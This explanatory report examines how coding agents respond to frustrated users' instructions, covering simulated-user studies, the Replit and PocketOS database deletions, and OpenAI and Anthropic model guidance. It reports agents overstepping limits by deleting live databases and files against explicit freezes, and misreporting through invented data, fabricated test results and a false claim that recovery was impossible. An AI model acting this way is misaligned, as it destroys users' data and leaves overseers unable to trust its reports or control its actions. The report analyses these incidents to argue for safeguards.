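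The simulator makes even an angry user eventually supply all the necessary information, so the table measures the effect of anger rather than missing details. When Shim and colleagues combined impatience with very short or unfinished messages, the damage was much greater. GPT-4.1 mini's success on bookings fell by 2.0 points with impatience, 4.5 with incomplete messages and 12.6 with both. On airline and retail tasks, the falls were 0.4, 0.1 and 7.4 points. If the same is true of coding, a message like "Still broken. Just fix it." could do more harm than the separate effects of its tone and vagueness would suggest.

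A user's contradictions may hurt an agent's performance more than impatience does. *Food4All* (2025) tested an assistant that refers people to food aid. The assistant's success rate fell from 92% to 82% when users contradicted themselves within a reply, and fell less when users were impatient.

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports sharp drops in performance when simulated users become more impatient, incoherent or sceptical. Other researchers later used these simulated users to test agents on airline and retail tasks, which again don't involve coding.

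*SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) comes closest to simulating a user who loses patience with a coding agent. The simulated user has a confidence score that changes every round. As the score falls, the user becomes more sceptical, and at zero the user leaves. On average, models passed over 75% of the tests for requested features when the user was a software architect and under 25% when the user couldn't code. This comparison shows how much the user's expertise matters but doesn't isolate the effect of falling confidence.

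### More realistic personas

Telling a language model to act impatient may not produce realistic behaviour. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead uses a program that writes personas and repeatedly revises the program so that the simulated conversations look more like real ones. It compares the two kinds of conversation on 19 measures, such as message length and how often the user pushes back.

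In retail conversations, annotators judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with the new personas and another only on conversations with the default user. In 239 live customer-service chats, the first agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the second 29.5%. Their rates of unwanted actions were 10.2% and 18.6%, respectively. With roughly 120 chats per agent, chance could easily explain the difference in completed tasks, though the difference in unwanted actions is more promising.

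The personas are less convincing in programming, where they were compared with real developers' messages from SWE-chat. The default simulated user scored 20 out of 100 for how closely its reactions to errors matched the developers', the new personas scored 49, and real developers scored 65. A single prompt asking for varied personas scored 47, so the more elaborate method barely improved the behaviour that matters most for frustration.

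### How real the frustration is

*SWE-WhatIf* classified the simulators' mistakes by comparing replays with the original sessions. The table gives the share of replays with at least one mistake of each kind:

| What the simulated user did wrong | SWE-WhatIf | SWE-Together | SWE-Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for something too early | 33.1% | 12.9% | 53.4% |
| Asked for extra work | 52.2% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
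| Let the agent carry on when the real user stepped in | 5.6% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Left out a request that still applied | 21.3% | 35.4% | 23.6% |

SWE-Together's simulated user is too passive to test how an agent handles frustration. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user intervenes at better times but often asks the agent to do things like review the changes again or rerun the checks. A diligent reviewer would ask for this, but a developer who writes "Stop asking" wants less checking. If the simulated user asks too early, it also makes the agent's job easier by revealing what the user wants sooner than the real user did.

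The simulator's design removes much of what makes instructions degrade. The simulator has information about which criteria are unmet and why, so it tends to write "clicking 2 does nothing" where the real developer wrote "Still broken. Just fix it." If a user refines a request without learning anything new, the intent model keeps only the final requirements, which removes some contradictions. The style profile covers habits such as message length and saying "please", but it describes the whole session, so it doesn't change as things go wrong.

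A simulated user that passes for human may still not act like one. In Wu and colleagues' study, people comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, so they could barely tell them apart. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tested simulated users on 2,460 tasks, found that you can't tell from a persona's conversation whether it will act in character. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which compared simulations with real participants in settings other than coding, suggests that simulated users may not capture how strongly people react to an AI system's visible traits.

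The replays measure success against goals taken from what the user asked for in the recording, so "delete the failing tests" in message 5 could become a goal. An agent that kept the tests and explained why would then lose points, even though it had protected the developer's project. Making the simulated user's anger more realistic wouldn't fix this. Testing how agents respond to escalating instructions would require a separate check for damage, such as whether the phone app still receives every order.

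## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database after he had spent more than a week giving the agent stricter and stricter instructions. Lemkin, who isn't a programmer, runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He was building an app on Replit, a website where users describe what they want and an agent writes and runs the code. He posted about the project on X as he worked, so his posts show how his mood and instructions changed.

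### From enthusiasm to a code freeze

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) reconstructs a timeline from Lemkin's posts, and the dates below mostly follow it. News outlets number the days differently and put the deletion on day 8 or day 9.

| July 2025 | What happened | What Lemkin did |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | The agent builds a prototype within hours | Describes features and bugs, and spends about 80% of his time checking the app |
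| 13 | Old faults return. The agent adds invented people and overwrites the database without asking | Keeps fixing the same problems |
| 14 | A good spell, then more invented data | Worries that the agent will overwrite his code "again and again" |
| 15 | Work continues | Starts isolating each day's changes to protect what works |
| 16 | The agent reports made-up test results and calls itself "lazy and deceptive" | Declares a code freeze, probably that night |
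| 17 | The agent improves the core pages but invents more data and misreports a test | Works late into the night |
| 18 | The live database is empty | Confronts the agent and posts screenshots |

He was enthusiastic and frustrated at the same time. In a post for SaaStr on 17 July, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. By then the agent had been making up data for days, and he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. He put his chances of finishing a commercial product at 50%.

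A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the code. According to *Bad vibes*, Jikguard's copy of a ZDNET article, Lemkin declared one after failing to restore an earlier working version. He went to bed and got up early the next day, eager to continue even though the agent kept ignoring his freezes.

### How the instructions changed

Lemkin's instructions shifted from describing what he wanted to forbidding actions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one rule as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SFist (2025) quotes another as "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Both quotations come from messages in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, so they may not be Lemkin's exact words.

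Lemkin also repeated himself in capitals, though it isn't clear what about. SaaStr says he gave eleven such warnings about the freeze. But in an article from The Register, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), his remark about the eleven warnings follows a description of a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been about fake data.

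Lemkin's messages became angrier, but also clearer and more cautious. He was adding safeguards, whereas an escalating user would remove them, so neither version fits the usual picture of a degraded instruction.

The only possible contradiction in his instructions is that he asked for new work during a freeze. If the freeze still applied on 17 July, his requests for better pages presumably gave permission to change those pages. An agent could reasonably be unsure whether those requests also covered fixing the next bug it found, but they plainly didn't cover wiping the database.

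### What the agent said about itself

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted live data, and called this "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduces. SaaStr says the app used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Hackaday (2025) attributes the deletion to a database push, a command that changes a database's structure to match the code.

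The explanation for the deletion comes almost entirely from the agent. It wrote that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked", and run commands without permission. When Lemkin asked it to rate the damage out of 100, it answered 95. The widely reported totals of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies also appeared in its messages, although SaaStr has since repeated them.

The agent's confession is weak evidence, like those in Vanik's logs, because it came in reply to an accusation. Lemkin had asked whether the agent deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". Also, if the results were already empty before the command ran, a bug may have hidden the data, or an earlier command may have removed it. A log of the commands would be stronger evidence than the confession.

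### The false report about recovery

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns the project to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore it. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article that credits Replit with the recovery. Hackaday had wrongly reported early on that everything was lost.

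The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback covers database changes. SaaStr describes the agent's claim as deception, but ignorance is at least as likely. Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin's failed rollback a day or two earlier may have made the claim easier to believe.

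A false report like this can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. A rollback discards everything done since the saved state, including the user's own edits. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started re-entering his contacts, each hour of work would have added to what a rollback would erase. SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery.

The agent could have written a more useful message by naming the command, saying which records were missing, and admitting that it hadn't checked whether a rollback would work. It could also have told Lemkin not to change anything until somebody had checked.

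Lemkin resumed work on 19 July with less enthusiasm. The next day he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit, and seconds later the agent broke another one. He then found that the agent couldn't guarantee that it would run a test without deleting a database, and concluded that Replit wasn't ready for non-programmers building commercial products.

But within days he said he would keep using Replit, Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. He did come to trust the agent's reports less, and told Fortune that he should have challenged its account of the deletion. SaaStr still builds everything on Replit, but now uses Claude as a second model to slow the Replit agent down.

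### Why capital letters didn't stop it

When a software team declares a freeze, it usually locks the code or withdraws people's permission to change it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a chat, so the agent could still reach the live database, and nothing except its own decisions prevented it from running a destructive command.

Repeating a warning may make a bad choice less likely, but eleven warnings don't work like eleven locks, because they all depend on the same model paying attention. Suppose that a plain warning leaves a 1% chance of a breach at each of 200 risky steps. The chance of at least one breach is 87%. If capital letters halve the risk at each step, it is still 63%. (These numbers are invented.)

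The effect of a warning also depends on how the agent interprets it. An agent might not count running a test as a change, even if the test empties a table. A read-only database account blocks the deletion however the agent interprets the word "freeze". Shin's experiment also supports using technical limits, since removing the batch-processing tool worked when the models' promises hadn't.

Barriers slow legitimate work, because somebody has to lift them when the database needs changing. That seems a small delay to accept for protecting live customer data, and barriers also save the user from having to type the same warning eleven times.

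### What Replit changed

Replit began separating development databases from live ones that weekend, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta release. Masad also promised one-click restores and a mode for planning without changing the code. Replit gave the agent access to the company's documentation, which should make false claims about rollbacks less likely.

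Replit still separates the development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the editor keeps using the development database after an app goes live, so changes there don't directly modify live data. The live database opens as read-only in Replit's database viewer. Replit now also has a Plan mode, which, according to Real Python, lets the agent draft a list of tasks before it touches any code or data.

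Two gaps remain. Publishing an update applies changes in the database's structure to the live database. Replit warns that this needs careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss, but an impatient user could publish a bad change without looking at it. Plan mode works as a freeze only while the user stays in it. SaaStr made a similar complaint in 2025, saying that a planning mode wouldn't truly enforce a freeze.

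### PocketOS, April 2026

Separate databases didn't protect PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. By the agent's own account, one of its rules, written in capitals and with a swear word, banned guessing.

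The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live data and the recent backups. PocketOS hadn't realised that an access token the agent had found allowed the deletion, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

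The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, and caused a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in force | No changes without explicit permission | No destructive commands unless explicitly asked |
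| Situation | Frustrated user, days of repeated faults | Routine task |
| How the agent reached live data | Development and live data shared a database | A token with more access than the company realised |
| Recovery | Rollback, which the agent had called impossible | Data recovered after a long outage, though recent backups were on the deleted volume |
| Main source for the agent's reasons | The agent's own messages | The agent's own messages |

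The PocketOS reports don't suggest that the user was angry before the deletion, so an agent can do this kind of damage without a frustrated user. Lemkin's anger may not have contributed to his loss either. The PocketOS case also shows that a barrier works only if it covers every credential the agent can find.

In both cases the agent broke a clear instruction, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent should obey a bad one. They also can't show how often such damage happens, because they made the news for being so severe. Such damage was rare in Tang and colleagues' recorded sessions.

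### When the user orders the deletion

Suppose the developer of the orders page loses patience and writes, "Just wipe the orders table and start again." The agent has an explicit instruction, so a rule like the one at PocketOS wouldn't stop it. It could confirm the target, make a backup or refuse. No experiment has compared these responses, but the incidents suggest an order in which to consider them.

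The agent should first find out exactly what it would delete. It can usually do this without asking the user, by checking which database it is connected to, how many orders the table holds and when the latest one arrived. If these are made-up orders in a test database, it should delete them without asking and tell the user that it did.

A target's name isn't enough to show which files a command will affect. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds after a user had told it to change only a test copy, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. The cause was a Windows junction, a folder that links to another folder. Checking where the links led could have prevented the deletion.

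If the orders are real, the agent should make a backup before it asks anything and store it where its own credentials can't delete it. Cross also describes William Baude, a law professor who asked Claude to renumber some pages in November 2026 and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them because Dropbox had kept old versions that Claude couldn't access. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent as blaming its "own carelessness". Admitting the mistake is better than giving a false report, but it doesn't help an angry user find a copy.

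Deleting the table can still do harm when there is a backup. Customers may find their orders missing while the table is empty, and the backup won't include orders that arrive after it was made. So the agent should still ask one question, such as "This is the live table, with 8,412 orders, the latest from two minutes ago. Delete them all?" A developer who thought this was the test database will notice the mistake at once. "Shall I proceed?" wouldn't show them the mistake, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown.

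The agent should ask this question even if the developer said "Stop asking" earlier. The developer probably meant small interruptions, and would hardly expect the message to cover the loss of every customer's order.

The agent should refuse if the developer has no authority over the data, or if it can't make a backup and the developer won't confirm the target. When it refuses, it can leave the live table alone and still create an empty one for development, which may be all the developer meant by "start again."

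A backup helps less with message 5. Git can restore any deleted tests that were already committed, but it can't take back code that colleagues or customers have received, so the agent should be more cautious about pushing code than about deleting tests.

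## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should treat users' instructions. The documents cover changed instructions, likely mistakes, risky actions and rude users, though not frustrated developers specifically. Their guidance is fairly easy to apply to the first three messages of the orders-page session, but it leaves a good deal unclear about how to respond to the last two.

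### The documents

OpenAI released the current version of its guidance document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The revision groups the guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, as OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still warns that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

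Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. The document acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. OpenAI's is therefore more likely to state definitely which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

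Both companies also write system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code. The chat prompts are only a rough guide to how Claude Code should behave.

The companies' published material about their coding products mostly favours persistence. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking questions, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* advertise GPT-5.4 as getting complex work done "with less back and forth".

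### Which instructions count

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* describes how a model should sort out conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz finds this part fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

Every instruction to OpenAI's models has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule, and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. A "developer" here is a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, so the person typing into Codex normally counts as a user. The model gathers all the instructions that might apply, then drops any that conflict with a higher level, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that seem mistaken.

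The new version has more guidance on working out what people want. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and cover several readings of an ambiguous one if it can. It should check with users who might not stand by their request after thinking it over. In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email. GPT can point out that the user may regret it, but shouldn't treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

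OpenAI applies the same reasoning to sycophancy. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee, when they need it most. But a model risks being paternalistic if it privately decides what someone really wants.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, say when a plan seems mistaken, and respect the person's final decision. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful just before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

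In September 2025 OpenAI added two rules for agents. An agent should stay within the scope the user has agreed to, like a consultant under contract. It should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. The second rule was a root rule until October 2026 and is now a user-level default, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

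### Rude and abusive users

Anthropic has changed its instructions to Claude about rude users several times. In an older version of its *System Prompts*, it told Claude to respond normally and mention the thumbs-down button. In November 2025 it added that Claude needn't apologise to someone who insults it and "can insist on kindness and dignity", even if the person is frustrated (Willison, 2025). The prompt for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning.

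Anthropic dropped that passage in September. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) instead tells Claude to own its mistakes and fix them without excessive apology. It also tells Claude not to become "increasingly submissive" if the user becomes abusive. Claude should "acknowledge what went wrong, stay on the problem, maintain self-respect". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has the same wording.

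This version suits a coding session much better than the one about kindness, because a developer whose page numbers are still broken after three attempts won't want to discuss manners. The advice on submissiveness is mainly about tone, but it would be inconsistent for an agent to avoid submissive wording and then delete tests because a user swore at it.

Claude may still be able to end abusive chats. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this. According to its reply, it would redirect the conversation several times, give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continued, following rules in an unpublished part of its instructions. This is weak evidence, because a model can be wrong about its own instructions. The published chat prompts don't show whether Claude Code can end abusive sessions.

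Ending a coding session seems harder to justify than ending a chat, since it could leave the project half-edited with nobody to explain the changes. Nothing in the five messages about the orders page comes close to persistent abuse.

### Telling a user to calm down

In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid claims about a user's mental state or motives, so replying "You seem frustrated, let's take this one step at a time" would break the rule. The November prompt for Opus 5 doesn't include this rule, but it has an instruction to treat people as capable adults. An agent can acknowledge the trouble without guessing at the user's feelings, for example by writing, "That's the third fix that hasn't worked."

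The Opus 5 prompt also tells Claude to put a person's wellbeing before the task if they express distress. That makes sense in a crisis, but a developer who writes "this page is killing me" almost certainly wants the page fixed.

OpenAI has adjusted its models' tone repeatedly:

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better at recognising distress and helping to "de-escalate conversations" |
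| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More "measured and grounded in tone" |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 in ChatGPT, mainly for free and low-cost plans | Shorter and less flattering |

The first three entries come from OpenAI's notes and the last from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI wrote that it made the March change in response to user feedback, and that tone can determine whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating.

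These notes don't show that calming language annoys people. They contain no measurements, are about chat, and don't mention telling users to calm down. The first two changes may even have made the models sound more soothing.

The evidence on apologies is a little more relevant. Engineers in Martinez Montes and Khojah's survey complained about them, and Shim and colleagues suspected that they made simulated users angrier. Soothing phrases probably have the same drawback, because the user has to read them before finding out whether anything works, but this is a guess for now.

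### Messages 1 to 3

"Add pagination to the orders page" could mean numbered pages or infinite scroll. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should notice that its next step depends on a guess about the user's goal and, if appropriate, ask the user. Few developers would want both interfaces, and building both would give them more code to review. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to attempt an ambiguous request before asking about it, and to ask at most one question per reply. Either company's rules would allow the agent to build a quick version and state its assumption.

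"No. Page numbers." settles the matter. Infinite scroll was the agent's own idea, so under the Spec it has no authority.

"Still broken. Just fix it." is vaguer, but it doesn't cancel any earlier instructions. If a model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, the 2025 Spec tells it to lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, so the agent should keep both the page numbers and the rule about the API. Anthropic's advice to acknowledge the mistake and stay on the problem also applies, and probably rules out a long apology. Neither piece of guidance specifies how many fixes can fail before the agent should propose a different approach.

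### Message 4: a later instruction against an earlier constraint

"Don't change the API" and the later "Make the server send 20 at a time" come from the same user, so they have equal authority. Under the 2025 Spec, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. On a literal reading, the API rule no longer applies and the agent should change the server.

But the two messages may not conflict. If the developer doesn't count an optional page setting as a change to the API, the agent can and must obey both.

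The Spec also tells the model to disregard an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. This rule fits if the developer has forgotten about the phone app, and almost as well if message 1 was the mistake, perhaps because the developer has since learned that only a server change will make the page fast enough. The agent may have good reason to think that one of the messages is mistaken without knowing which one to disregard.

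The October 2026 version is more helpful because it requires GPT to check with the user when they might not endorse a request on reflection. A shop owner probably wouldn't endorse hiding most of the orders from the phone app. So OpenAI's rules together favour a short check, even though the rule about later messages would allow the agent to go ahead.

Mowshowitz notes a new rule that GPT shouldn't get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. For example, the agent couldn't leave the API files alone but put the limit of 20 in the database query they use, because the phone app would lose the same orders. It also shouldn't split the list in the browser and report that it did what the developer asked. Splitting the list and telling the developer is much better, though it still isn't what the message requested.

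Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution to be more suspicious of requests that loosen its restrictions than of requests to be more careful. Anthropic meant this for Claude's default behaviours, but it seems to extend to a project's rules. If the developer had asked for 20 at a time first and only later written "Don't change the API," an agent that wrongly took the later message as final would lose some work. In the actual order, the same error breaks the phone app. OpenAI's rule about later messages is the same for both orders, which is the clearest difference between the companies on message 4.

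The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude generally not to quote or paraphrase the user's messages, because this can seem rude. That may be true in a chat, but a coding agent should probably make an exception for constraints the developer has set. When a new instruction conflicts with one, the quickest way to show the developer is to quote it, as in "Earlier you said 'Don't change the API.' Does that still hold?"

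All of this assumes that the agent can still see message 1, and the 2025 Spec acknowledges that ChatGPT cuts long conversations short.

### Message 5: delete the tests and push

"Stop asking" rules out questions about small choices, but it doesn't stop the agent from telling the developer things.

The deletion is easier to judge than the push. The developer explicitly asked for it and can override the preference for reversible actions, because OpenAI's rule on side effects is now only a user-level default. But the request doesn't mean the developer doesn't want to hear about the consequences, so the agent should at least report that the tests fail because the server change affects the phone app.

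The push is more like the angry email, because the developer may regret it when it's too late to take back. But OpenAI says that GPT "can surface these considerations" when appropriate, which allows a pause before pushing but doesn't clearly require one.

Two of OpenAI's other values strengthen the case for a pause. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care means attending to everyone affected. That could include colleagues who build on main and customers who use the phone app, who haven't agreed to the user's instructions.

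Anthropic's constitution gives a slightly firmer answer, since it recommends stopping for confirmation at moments like this, when a push may break a live app. But an outright refusal would be hard to defend, because the Opus 5 prompt reserves refusals for "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and a shop's phone app showing too few orders probably doesn't qualify. The same prompt tells Claude not to reverse a correct refusal because of an emotional appeal, but that rule is about weapons.

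If the developer reads the warning and replies, "Yes, I know. Push it," both companies' principles point towards pushing. The documents leave room for disagreement about whether the agent has to wait for that reply.

### The case for one warning and then compliance

One view is that the agent should state its concern once and then do as it's told. The developer owns the project, will answer for the result, and may know things the agent doesn't. For example, the phone app may have closed down last week, or the failing tests may be due for replacement. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position in roughly these terms, with the AI warning people about foolish choices and then letting them choose.

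The agent's record also supports this view. By message 5 it has misread the request once and failed to fix the page twice, which is a poor basis for claiming to know what the developer wants better than the developer does.

### The case for checking first

The other view is that a frustrated instruction may not accurately reflect what the person wants. The developer asked the agent to delete the failing tests to get the feature finished, and may not know that the tests have found a real fault. If so, the developer isn't making a well-informed choice. On this view, checking with the developer first gives them that information and leaves the decision with them.

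The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. The agent would be treating an annoyed adult as less competent than a calm one because of a mood it can't read reliably. It would also be disobeying a very clear instruction, "Stop asking". If the agent can always decide that the user doesn't mean an order, the user can't give one that the agent has to follow.

The best reply to this objection is that the developer's mood shouldn't affect whether the agent checks. The agent should check because the push is hard to undo and the developer seems to lack an important fact, and it should ask a cheerful developer the same question. That way, the developer doesn't lose authority by being angry. The agent should also ask only once and treat the answer as final unless something new turns up. This doesn't remove the objection entirely, since the agent has still asked the developer a question after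 being told not to.

OpenAI's angry-email example doesn't help much with this, because hardly anyone would mind a brief reminder before sending an angry email. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy in this way and don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. In a harder example, the user would say in advance that they don't want the reminder.

The two views are closer than they look. A warning is only useful if the developer can act on it. If the agent deletes committed tests and explains the problem in the same reply, the developer can still restore them, but if it pushes to main, the code has already gone out by the time they read the warning. So even someone who favours one warning followed by compliance has a reason to want the agent to wait for an answer before pushing. The agent should normally carry out the deletion, and nearly everything else in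 the session, without waiting for one.
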